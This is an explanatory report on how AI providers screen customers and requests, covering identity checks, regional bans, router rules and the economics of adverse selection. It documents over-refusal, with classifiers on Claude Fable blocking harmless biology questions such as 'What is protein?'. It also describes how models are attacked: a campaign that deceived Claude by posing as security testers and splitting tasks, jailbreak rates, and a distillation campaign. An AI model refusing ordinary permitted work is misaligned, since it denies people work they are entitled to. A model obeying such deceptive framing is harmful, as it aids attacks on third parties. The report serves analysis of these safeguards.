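# Customer screening and adverse selection in the market for AI model access

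## What does it mean to screen customers for access to an AI model?

Customer screening for AI models means checking customers, or the requests they send, to refuse or limit those likely to cause harm. A company selling access to a model may ask for an identity document, an employer and a reason for wanting access before it opens the model's strongest capabilities. It may also run software that reads each request and blocks some of them. Governments already require banks to establish who their clients are and turn away known fraudsters under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and a US framework recommends that companies making synthetic DNA verify that a buyer belongs to the scientific community. Google DeepMind drew on both examples when it proposed vetting AI customers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

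The checks are meant to identify misusers, customers who would use a model to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working towards a biological weapon. Everyone else is a legitimate customer but has to go through the checks too. A researcher who passes still loses time and hands over private information, and this burden is the check's friction. Turning a researcher away by mistake is a wrongful refusal. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biological questions, treats such refusals as a burden on people who rely on AI for legitimate science. Other companies sell similar models and ask fewer questions, so burdensome checks may not last. Economists have studied similar problems in insurance and lending, but no established body of work answers the question for AI, so applying their theory here requires inference.

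### Who sells access

An AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the numbers set during training that it uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of access that companies give to their models, from most to least restricted. A company can keep the model entirely to itself, let people use it through an app, let customers' software send it requests through a programming interface (API), let customers adjust the model to their needs, or publish the weights for anyone to download. When customers use an app or an API, each request goes to a machine that someone else controls, and whoever controls the machine can read the request, refuse it or close the account.

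The company that screens customers is often not the developer that trained the model. Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure sell other companies' models along with computing power. AWS's *Models at a glance* advertises hundreds of models and says customers can switch between them without rewriting code. Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required software developers to use Azure for most OpenAI services, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). By June, AWS was selling both OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, InfoQ (2026) reported.

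A customer can therefore reach the same model through several sellers, and each seller may know different things about the customer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that when a request comes through a third-party platform, it may know less about who the user is and what the request is for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists inconsistent customer verification among cloud companies' current gaps, and notes that regulators have no binding scheme for verifying who gets access to a model.

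Routers add another layer by giving users access to models from many providers through one account. OpenRouter, a large router, offers more than 500 models from over 80 providers, according to its home page, *The Unified Interface For Every Model*. A user signs up with a Google or GitHub login or a cryptocurrency wallet, buys credit that works with every model, and receives a key. If one provider's service goes down, the router can pass the request to another that runs the same model. Many firms, however, bypass routers and buy directly from developers or through cloud platforms, as Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* notes in its analysis of OpenRouter's traffic.

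Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model far more easily than from a closed one, and that nobody can recall the copies after release. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them.

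Open models are free to download, but running a large one takes a lot of hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one published set-up for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who want a model of that size will pay a company to run it for them. That company is a provider just as OpenAI is, because it sells access to a model and decides what to ask its customers, but it may have had no part in training the model or in any safety promises the developer made.

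### Customers, requests and models

A provider can check the customer, check the request, or limit what the model can do for everyone. People often confuse these three measures. Only the first two are screening, because only they let the provider serve some customers or requests and refuse others.

Limiting the model means removing or weakening a dangerous ability for every user. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this in October 2026 with its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reported that the company removed cyber-related data from the training material. The model then scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. A developer that plans to publish its weights has few other options, since it cannot screen users once the files are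 in circulation. But the cuts weaken the model as much for an engineer testing a hospital's defences as for an intruder. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better access than attackers, adds that a developer can restrict a model's general functions, which is easy but crude, or only its cyber abilities, which spares other users but in some cases needs further research.

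A request check examines what the customer typed or what the model is about to answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also run classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. The check works on anonymous customers and leaves most of them undisturbed, but nearly all its information comes from the person under suspicion. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape immunity and knows that a plain request for help would be refused. Wybitul uses the term "decomposition attack" for splitting a forbidden project into innocuous questions like this one.

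Checking the customer brings in facts from outside the conversation, such as an identity document, a university post or a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. Wybitul proposes combining this with the request check. Software would sort each answer by subject and risk, and most subjects would stay open to everyone. When an answer fell into a restricted class, the software would check whether the customer held the matching credential. If not, it could refuse and name the verification required or, if it was unsure of the classification, let the answer through and keep a closer log. A verified tier is a level of access with fewer refusals, open only to customers who have proved their identity and purpose. Wybitul reports no trial of the design, and *BioTIER* lists reasons to expect trouble in practice: customers may share or fake credentials, and a passport doesn't show what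 its holder intends.

### Why it matters who is asking

Dual-use capabilities can serve both harmful and harmless ends. Computer security is the clearest case, because a model that can find the flaws in a program helps the program's owner repair them and helps an intruder exploit them. OpenAI gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), when it began verifying security professionals. Attackers and defenders can use the same words, so a provider that wants to tell them apart needs to know who they are and what the work is for. OpenAI later stated the general principle that the risk depends on the user as well as on the model.

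A customer's stated purpose is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can state one. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025), the operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that looked routine in isolation. A few of the intrusions succeeded. A check on the customer could have required evidence that the security firm existed, which is harder to invent than a claim in a prompt. It might still have failed, since a state-backed group is better able than most to produce convincing documents.

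### Cars, insurance and loans

The economic theory starts with the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where owners know whether their cars are good but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. Buyers will pay only what the average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that too little and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale. Buyers then offer less, and owners of middling cars keep theirs too. In Akerlof's worked example, no cars sell at any price, even though buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does.

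Akerlof then turned to medical insurance for people over 65, where the buyer has the hidden knowledge. As the premium rises, healthier applicants drop out, leaving those most certain that they will need treatment. Insurance textbooks already called this adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the customers who cost the most to serve when the seller cannot tell which customers those are. Insurance is the closer parallel to AI access, since in both the customer knows something that the seller would like to know.

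Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney generalise from such cases in *The IO of selection markets*. In a conventional market, the seller's cost does not depend on who buys. A loaf of bread costs the baker the same whoever eats it. In a selection market, customers differ in what they cost the seller as well as in what they are willing to pay. A loan, for example, costs the lender far more if the borrower doesn't repay it. Besides trying to sell more, firms in these markets try to attract the low-cost customers and leave the high-cost ones to rivals, a practice known as cream-skimming. Akerlof's sellers could adjust only the price, but Rothschild and Stiglitz later let insurers change the contract too. An identity check is more like a contract term than a price.

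Selection can also work in the seller's favour. Einav and colleagues mention long-term care insurance, which brokers joke appeals to the "healthy, wealthy, and anxious". Whether an offer attracts good or bad risks therefore has to be determined case by case, and theory alone does not settle it for AI.

### Who pays for the harm

AI access has the main ingredients of a selection market. Customers differ widely in the damage they might do, and they know their own intentions better than any provider can. But an insurer pays its risky customers' claims and a bank absorbs its borrowers' defaults, whereas when a customer uses a model to break into a factory's network, the factory bears the loss and the provider still collects its fee. Damage to people other than the provider and the customer is called third-party harm. The 2025 espionage campaign, which had about 30 targets, is an example. The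 computing power for an answer costs the same whether a nurse or a thief asks. A provider that cared only about its own costs and revenue might therefore have no reason to care who buys, and for that provider AI access would be a conventional market, even if some customers were dangerous to other people.

Providers bear some of the damage from misuse themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that reputational, legal and commercial constraints give the leading AI companies an incentive to release their models safely. The seller's share of harm is the fraction of the damage that falls on the provider through liability, penalties or lost reputation. When that share is near zero, misusers harm the public but are still profitable customers. As it grows, they become costly to serve and the lessons of insurance start to apply. The share presumably varies widely between providers. A famous developer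 with banks and hospitals among its clients has more to lose from a scandal than an obscure host running weights trained by someone else.

The parallel with insurance and lending is also loose because AI providers have less information about outcomes. Insurers keep detailed records of claims and lenders track defaults, so both eventually learn which customers were expensive. An AI provider may never find out that an answer about viral proteins contributed to harm, so it has to guess what misusers look like from the few it has caught.

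### The unscreened rival

Suppose one provider screens its customers and a rival with a similar model does not. GLM-5.2 is close to being such a rival. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found it only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks in the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Tom's Hardware reported that the model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark of command-line work, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. The low price surely has causes other than the missing checks, but a customer choosing between the two providers would weigh price, capability and screening together.

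A rival that does not screen attracts legitimate customers because it is cheaper and they don't have to wait for approval or risk being wrongly refused. It attracts misusers because it lets them in. Both groups therefore have reason to leave a provider that screens, but their departures affect it in opposite ways. When misusers leave, the provider avoids its share of the harm they would have done, although their victims are no better off if the misusers do the same harm elsewhere. Losing legitimate customers deprives the provider of the income that pays for the checks, and misusers who passed those checks become a larger share of the remaining customers. Whether screening lasts depends on which effect is stronger, and a provider that bears none of the harm has little to offset the lost sales.

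## How do providers check who their customers are?

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked some but not all customers to prove who they were. A check usually begins when a customer applies for a restricted model, when an account looks suspicious, or when a business wants to pass access on to others. Providers may look at anything from a passport to who owns a firm. The evidence they use determines which misusers a check can catch and how much trouble it causes legitimate customers.

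### Proving that an organisation exists

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization status for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Singh (2025) reported in Business Standard that a developer would need a government-issued ID from a country OpenAI supports. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organisations would not qualify. Without such a limit, a person whose company OpenAI had banned could register another the next day. But the limit also affects people with honest reasons to manage several organisations, as a developer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*.

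*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the research firm Forrester, gives two likely reasons for the policy. OpenAI could block malicious developers and those based in rogue countries, and it could tie each developer to a single client organisation, which would make the organisations easier to vet.

OpenAI has since expanded the check. Its *API Organization Verification* describes two parts, and a product may require either or both. For business verification, the customer gives the organisation's legal name, its address and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI also asks what the organisation does or how it plans to use the models, and the applicant may have to show that they are entitled to act for it. OpenAI may compare the answers with business registers and tax records.

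To verify their identity with OpenAI, a person photographs an original, physical identity document and may have to take a selfie to match it. OpenAI does not accept scans, screenshots or digital driving licences. It has also tightened the 90-day limit, so each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more can lead to a block.

An applicant who fails the check keeps their existing access but does not gain what passing would have unlocked. A wrongful refusal is therefore less damaging than a closed account, but it can be hard to reverse. OpenAI's staff cannot override the result or give further details, and the applicant can retry or appeal only where the process offers it. Applicants who pass may still need separate approval for a particular model.

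OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for identity documents to check that they are eligible to use its services. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company allows no exceptions.

### A verified tier for security work

A business register can show that a company exists, but not whether it should get help finding software flaws. OpenAI judges this through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it launched in February 2026 to give verified security professionals fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) states the principle that defenders should have broad access, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

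Many of the first organisations OpenAI named were large and well known, including the banks JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to security teams, and the first recipients included specialists such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits. It gave government testers in the United States and Britain a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

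The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and research into new vulnerabilities, and only businesses can apply for it.

The tiers also differ in which models they affect, and OpenAI asks for the most evidence for access to the models that could do the most damage. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra applies the same safeguards to them as to unverified customers. Red customers get fewer refusals from both models and can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a more advanced version, customers need a further approval and must send their requests from internet addresses on an approved list.

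According to OpenAI, an individual who wants Blue must have an eligible paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security turned on, and at least one physical security key before the identity check can begin. The key is a small device that stores a login credential which nobody can copy to another machine. Persona, an identity verification company, carries out the check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government identity document, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Applicants under 18 are not eligible.

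Biometric Update gave 1 September 2026 as the start of the security-key requirement, while OpenAI's support page lists a deadline of 1 October for existing users. The identity check links a real person to an account when that person applies, and the key then makes it harder for somebody else to take over the account. Takeover is a particular concern because a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

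A customer who doesn't meet the requirements goes back to standard access and can still use ChatGPT. Someone who turns off the security setting can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply, and may be refused. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts, including any that belonged to legitimate customers. It apologised and invited the owners to reapply.

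Organisations go through a separate review. An administrator submits the application, and OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI may reject applicants even if they have signed a contract or bought a product.

After a customer is approved, an administrator must still choose which employees or software projects may use the tier, and Daybreak must then be enabled for the request. Customers may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into a product for their own clients. OpenAI's software checks approved customers' requests less strictly, but it still blocks some that look offensive or ambiguous.

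### Anthropic's identity checks

When Anthropic presented its Mythos model in early April 2026, it stressed the cybersecurity risks, limited the launch and planned to widen access in phases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A closed release keeps out nearly all misusers, along with nearly all legitimate customers. In June, the US government asked OpenAI for a similarly limited release of GPT-5.6, and officials approved the first customers one at a time, according to Gold (2026), *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

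Anthropic began introducing identity checks for its widely sold models in April 2026, also through Persona. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: a request for certain capabilities, a routine platform integrity inspection, and other safety or compliance measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling access without permission can also lead to a check.

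The customer needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic expects the process to take under five minutes. Persona keeps the images, but Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as to review an appeal. If the check fails because of a blurred photo or an expired ID, the customer can try several times and then ask Anthropic for help.

Anthropic can ban customers even after verifying their identity, for reasons that include repeated breaches of its rules, registration from an unsupported location and being under 18. The document that proves who a customer is may therefore also provide evidence for banning them. The customer can appeal, and Anthropic's safeguards team can then investigate.

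The results have sometimes seemed inconsistent to users. EconoTimes described a subscriber who said Anthropic revoked their access after a review had accepted their Chinese passport. Another reported passing a check on 31 October, then losing the account after a second review on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. By that date Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures, so these reports cannot show how often it refuses legitimate customers.

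Anthropic also watches what customers do after they join. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) allows it to respond to a suspected breach with a warning, slower service, limits, suspension or a permanent ban. The policy covers both direct customers and people who reach Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller.

### Where a customer is based and who owns it

Anthropic excludes some customers regardless of how they plan to use its models. Its terms have long barred use in certain regions, including China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in those regions, wherever the companies operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). A software firm in Singapore would be barred if a Chinese parent company owned 60% of it.

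A new version of Anthropic's rules took effect on 12 November 2026, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that a business is ineligible if it is headquartered or legally registered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there control it or own a majority stake. Anthropic described this as a clarification of its existing policy.

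Employees of a Russian company cannot use Claude for that company even when they work from a country where Claude is available, as Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) explained. The restriction covers the Claude app, its coding tool and the API, and the Claude models that cloud platforms and authorised intermediaries sell.

A customer's location and ownership are crude evidence of whether it will misuse a model. Anthropic's rule excludes both a hospital in Moscow and a front for Russian intelligence, although only the front is likely to attack anyone. If the rule is meant to stop misuse, it wrongly excludes the hospital even when Anthropic applies it correctly. The hospital's good intentions are irrelevant if the rule is instead meant to keep the technology from rival states and their companies.

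Ownership information is harder to collect than a passport. An employee's identity document does not show who owns the employer, and a business register may list only the first in a chain of holding companies. Anthropic would have to trace the chain itself or rely on what the customer discloses.

The excluded companies still want access. Vedomosti reported that in July 2026 market participants estimated the market for Russian platforms offering businesses foreign AI models, including Claude, at about 3 billion roubles a year.

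### Customers who arrive through a router

Developers know less about customers who come through intermediaries, and OpenAI tried to learn more about them with a rule that took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require any service that gives other people direct access to the company's models to get its approval first. The rule covers routers and AI gateways, which manage software's requests to models. A company that only uses a model inside its own product, such as a travel company whose app answers questions with GPT, does not need approval under this rule.

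An approved intermediary takes on some of the screening. It must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any problems it finds and align its enforcement with that of other services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the rule, interpreted the last condition to mean that if one router expels a user, the others must refuse that user too. This would address a weakness in any check made by only one seller, since an expelled user can otherwise move to another seller of the same model.

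Some routers would have to change substantially to comply. Huxiu singled out b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, where customers log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. The service has more than 2 million users and has handled up to 18.69 billion tokens in one day (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). To investigate misuse and enforce bans, b.ai would need a way to tell when the same person returns. Huxiu concluded that b.ai must either rebuild its service or stop offering GPT.

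The rule also has commercial uses. Huxiu reported that some intermediaries use pools of cheap accounts to sell OpenAI access at 5% to 30% of the official price, which cuts into OpenAI's income. In one audit, models reached through intermediaries scored as much as 47% below OpenAI's own service, and nearly 46% of tests could not confirm that the model was the one advertised. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI wants to keep intermediaries in business because they serve customers it would struggle to reach and can help it watch for copying. OpenAI says it aims to keep safeguards consistent across services, so the other motives are Huxiu's interpretation.

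If OpenAI enforces it, the rule will also change how routers compete. Approved routers can compete for GPT customers on price or speed, but not by openly dropping the required checks. Huxiu expects approval to become an advantage for large, compliant services such as OpenRouter. However, the rule covers only OpenAI's models, so a router that gives up GPT can still offer models whose developers set no such condition.

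### What the checks reveal

An identity document is useful mainly because it lets the provider enforce a ban and gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. Evidence of affiliation, such as a business registration, makes a claimed purpose easier to test. If a company says it needs to examine malware, a reviewer can find out whether it does security work. Ownership records show who might ultimately benefit from the access.

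A customer's stated purpose bears more directly on harm, but the customer can invent it. Past behaviour is harder to fake because it is what the customer has done with the model. But a new customer has no past behaviour to check, and a patient misuser may behave well until they are ready to do harm. People can defeat any of these checks by deception or by acting through someone else, so a provider has a better chance of catching them if it combines several kinds of evidence than if it relies on a single document.

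The table compares the main checks in use at the end of 2026, with b.ai's sign-up before any changes as a contrast.

| Check | What triggers it | What the provider examines | What passing unlocks | What happens on failure | What it mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | A request for certain models, features or programmes | Business records, a physical identity document, or both; sometimes a selfie | The restricted product, unless it needs further approval | Existing access continues | Identity, affiliation and some evidence of purpose |
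| Daybreak Blue for individuals | An application | Paid plan, security key, identity document and intended use | Fewer refusals on some models | Standard access | Identity and stated purpose |
| Daybreak Red | An application from a business | The organisation, its security capabilities and its planned work | Fewer refusals on newer models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber | Standard access | Affiliation and stated purpose |
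| OpenAI router approval | Offering others direct access to OpenAI's models | The intermediary's safeguards and enforcement | Permission to provide that access | No permission to provide it | The intermediary's practices, but not directly its users |
| Anthropic identity check | Certain capabilities, routine inspections, or signs of a breach | A physical identity document and sometimes a selfie | Continued use, or the capability requested | Further attempts, then a request for help | Identity and age |
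| Anthropic regional rule | Any use of Claude | Location, registration, headquarters and ownership | Eligibility to use Claude | Exclusion, including through cloud platforms | Location and ownership |
| b.ai sign-up | Opening an account | A blockchain login and an anonymous payment | The models b.ai offers | Not applicable | Almost nothing |

### Misuse and copying

Some of these checks protect the provider as much as the public. A customer can pay for a stronger model's answers and train a competing model on them, a practice called distillation. Unlike the harm from misuse, which falls on third parties, most of the loss from distillation falls on the provider that developed the model. That provider therefore has a commercial reason to screen for distillation even if no law or scandal forces it to.

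OpenAI described a large attempt of this kind on 30 September 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), the operators wanted the model's step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to customers, to train another model. The activity began quietly on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, an average of fewer than four each. OpenAI later found a related group of more than 15,000 users and had stopped their activity by 28 July.

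Each account made so few requests that OpenAI would have learned little by examining customers one at a time. It found the pattern by looking at many accounts together. Its response included suspending accounts, monitoring related networks and tightening registration controls. It also shared its findings with government bodies and, through an industry alliance called the Frontier Model Forum, with other developers.

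OpenAI's usage policies that took effect in November forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to train a substitute for them. The ban also covers people who only prepare the training data for someone else. OpenAI says the ban is for safety, because training on a model's outputs can pass on its capabilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, since people who want to misuse a model could turn to a copy that refuses less. But OpenAI would have reason to forbid copying even if every copy were safe. It publicly accused competitors, some of them Chinese, of distillation as early as January 2025.

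When Anthropic tightened its ownership rule in 2025, it openly cited a commercial concern, warning that companies from excluded regions could use distillation to advance their own AI development and compete with American and allied firms. Daybreak is the clearest case of a check aimed at misuse, since its questions about defensive work would do little to identify someone collecting training data. Organisation verification and router approval can guard against both competitors and misuse. Limiting each person to one verified account hinders a competitor who needs thousands of accounts and stops a banned intruder from registering again.

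A provider that has already paid for identity checks to prevent copying can probably use them to screen for misuse at a modest extra cost, but it may not check enough of its customers. Copying a model takes a great many answers, so a provider worried only about copying could ignore small accounts, and a misuser may need only one small account. The motive to prevent copying is also weakest for open-weight models, where screening is already thinnest. A developer that publishes its weights has made the model available to anyone who wants to generate training data from it, and a company that merely hosts those weights earns money from every answer it sells, including the ones a competitor uses for training.

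## What does screening cost, and who pays for it?

A provider that screens its customers pays for document checks, staff and computing power for its classifiers. It can recover some of this by charging every customer a little more. The customers it checks also give up time and private information, and some lose work because the provider wrongly refuses them. These losses also reduce the provider's income when people abandon a sign-up form or take their work elsewhere, and they are probably larger than the direct cost of the checks.

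### Identity checks and abandoned sign-ups

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to check documents, and they also need staff to handle appeals and review businesses. For comparison, Fenergo, which sells compliance software, estimated that know-your-customer reviews cost a corporate and institutional bank $60 million a year and a commercial bank $175 million (FF News, 2024). These totals can't be converted into a cost per AI customer, because banks repeat their reviews for as long as a client stays. Comparing a selfie with a passport should cost far less than a bank's review, though OpenAI's review of a security firm's abilities and planned work is closer to what a bank does.

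Business customers spend staff time as well. Forrester advised firms that use OpenAI to set up an internal process for granting and withdrawing employees' access to AI models. The checks can be unreliable even when everyone is honest. In PYMNTS's *When ‘Good Enough’ Isn’t Enough* (2026), nearly 75% of financial firms said identity verification technology produced inconsistent results, and more than half reported excessive checks that frustrated customers.

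Losing customers to screening can easily cost a provider more than the checks do. In a made-up example, a check costs $3 and each legitimate customer brings in $100 of profit a year. Checking 1,000 applicants costs $3,000. If 30 legitimate applicants give up because of the check, the provider loses another $3,000 in the first year, and more if they would have stayed longer.

The nearest measured abandonment rates come from banking rather than AI. EMARKETER's *Banks have a major digital account opening problem* cites an Alkami study that found customers abandoned more than three online applications for every account they opened, so over 75% of applications failed to produce an account. Identity checks caused only some of the abandonment. Applicants also gave up when they had to visit a branch or when a half-finished form didn't carry over to another device.

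Surveys also suggest that screening drives customers away, but they are weaker evidence. IDnow's *EUDI Wallet Friction Vs Conversion*, based on a survey of 2,000 Europeans, put abandonment at 46% overall and 56% among people aged 18 to 29. These figures are self-reported, and IDnow sells identity checks. *More Financial Institutions Suffer Onboarding Abandonment* (Burroughes, 2026) reports a Fenergo survey of 600 decision-makers at financial institutions, in which 70% said they had lost clients in the past year because of slow onboarding, up from 67% in 2024 and 48% in 2023. The survey figure doesn't show how many clients each institution lost.

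People may abandon AI sign-ups more or less often than bank account applications. Every bank checks identity, but someone who wants a chatbot can often find one without an identity check. On the other hand, many AI checks apply only to an extra capability. A customer who abandons OpenAI's organisation check keeps their existing access, and OpenAI may continue to earn money from them.

Extra checks also deter some people more than others. FICO's *The Hidden Costs of Friction*, which draws on a survey of 18,000 consumers, concluded that they push legitimate customers away and often fail to stop determined fraudsters. FICO has a commercial interest in smoother checks, but the reasoning plausibly applies to AI too. A student with a passing interest in a restricted model may not bother to find a passport, while someone planning a serious attack has a strong reason to persist.

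Some people object to the loss of privacy, however quick the process is. When Anthropic introduced its checks, Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* predicted that they might be unpopular and damage the company's reputation for privacy. It pointed to Discord, a chat service that delayed a wider rollout of face scans and ID checks after users protested. Anthropic said it would not train models on the identity data or share it for marketing. But its contract lets Persona use the data to improve fraud prevention, so a customer's passport may be used for more than that customer's own check.

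### The computing cost of reading every request

Classifiers add a cost to every request, including those from customers whose identity is never checked. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may discuss. In the first version, from early 2025, one classifier checked the customer's request and another checked the model's answer. Anthropic reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

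*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this cost. Anthropic first tried a single classifier that read each answer together with the question, which made attacks harder but cost 50% more than the original pair. It then added a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive to run, that read every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, roughly 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. Because the smaller classifier read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's cost.

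The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The final system used less than a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier. Adding half to the original 23.7% and dividing by 40 gives about 0.9%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% extra computing on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would presumably be higher for a smaller model, since the second-stage classifier would need about the same amount of computing while the answers would need less.

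The final system achieved this saving without weakening protection. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any version Anthropic had tested. However, the classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider that also wants to catch hacking needs further training and testing, and may also need more computing.

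Monitoring AI agents can still be expensive. According to *Exstill* (2026), which summarises how the large developers check their traffic, OpenAI monitors all work in which its Astra model uses tools and acknowledges a "significant compute cost". That system looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than the customer, but a provider that checked long agent sessions for customer misuse would face a similar cost. Elsewhere, OpenAI saves money by using small classifiers to choose what a slower, more capable one examines. It sometimes runs the slower check separately to avoid making customers wait, so some answers presumably arrive before the check has finished.

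The provider pays for the computing first, and can pass the cost on to customers if it can raise prices without losing them to a rival. An extra 1% would be hard to notice among ordinary price changes, but an extra 23.7% could decide where a heavy user buys. Designing and testing the classifiers costs the same however many customers a provider has, so a large developer can spread that cost over more customers than a small company hosting somebody else's model.

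### Wrongful refusals

The first Constitutional Classifiers increased refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that blocked no requests. If mistakes were spread evenly, a customer who sent 100 requests a day would have encountered one every two or three days under the first system and about every 20 days under the 2026 system.

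False positives are concentrated in a few subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam and 26% of those from a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough to distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. A product can therefore have a low average false positive rate and still be nearly unusable for a chemist.

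Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was an extreme case. Anthropic sells Fable widely but offers Mythos, a less restricted version of the same model, only to approved customers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Biology users fared much worse. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described a journalist who was moved to the weaker model after asking "What is protein?"

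In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester put 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable and the older Opus 4.8. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The safeguards blocked every high-school biology question, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology and none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 5%. Blocked questions in this test returned an error instead of a weaker answer, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a longer job involving several AI agents.

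A customer whose request is diverted to a weaker model still gets less than they paid for. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards in place. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable completed itself and 17.6% for those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of that gap.

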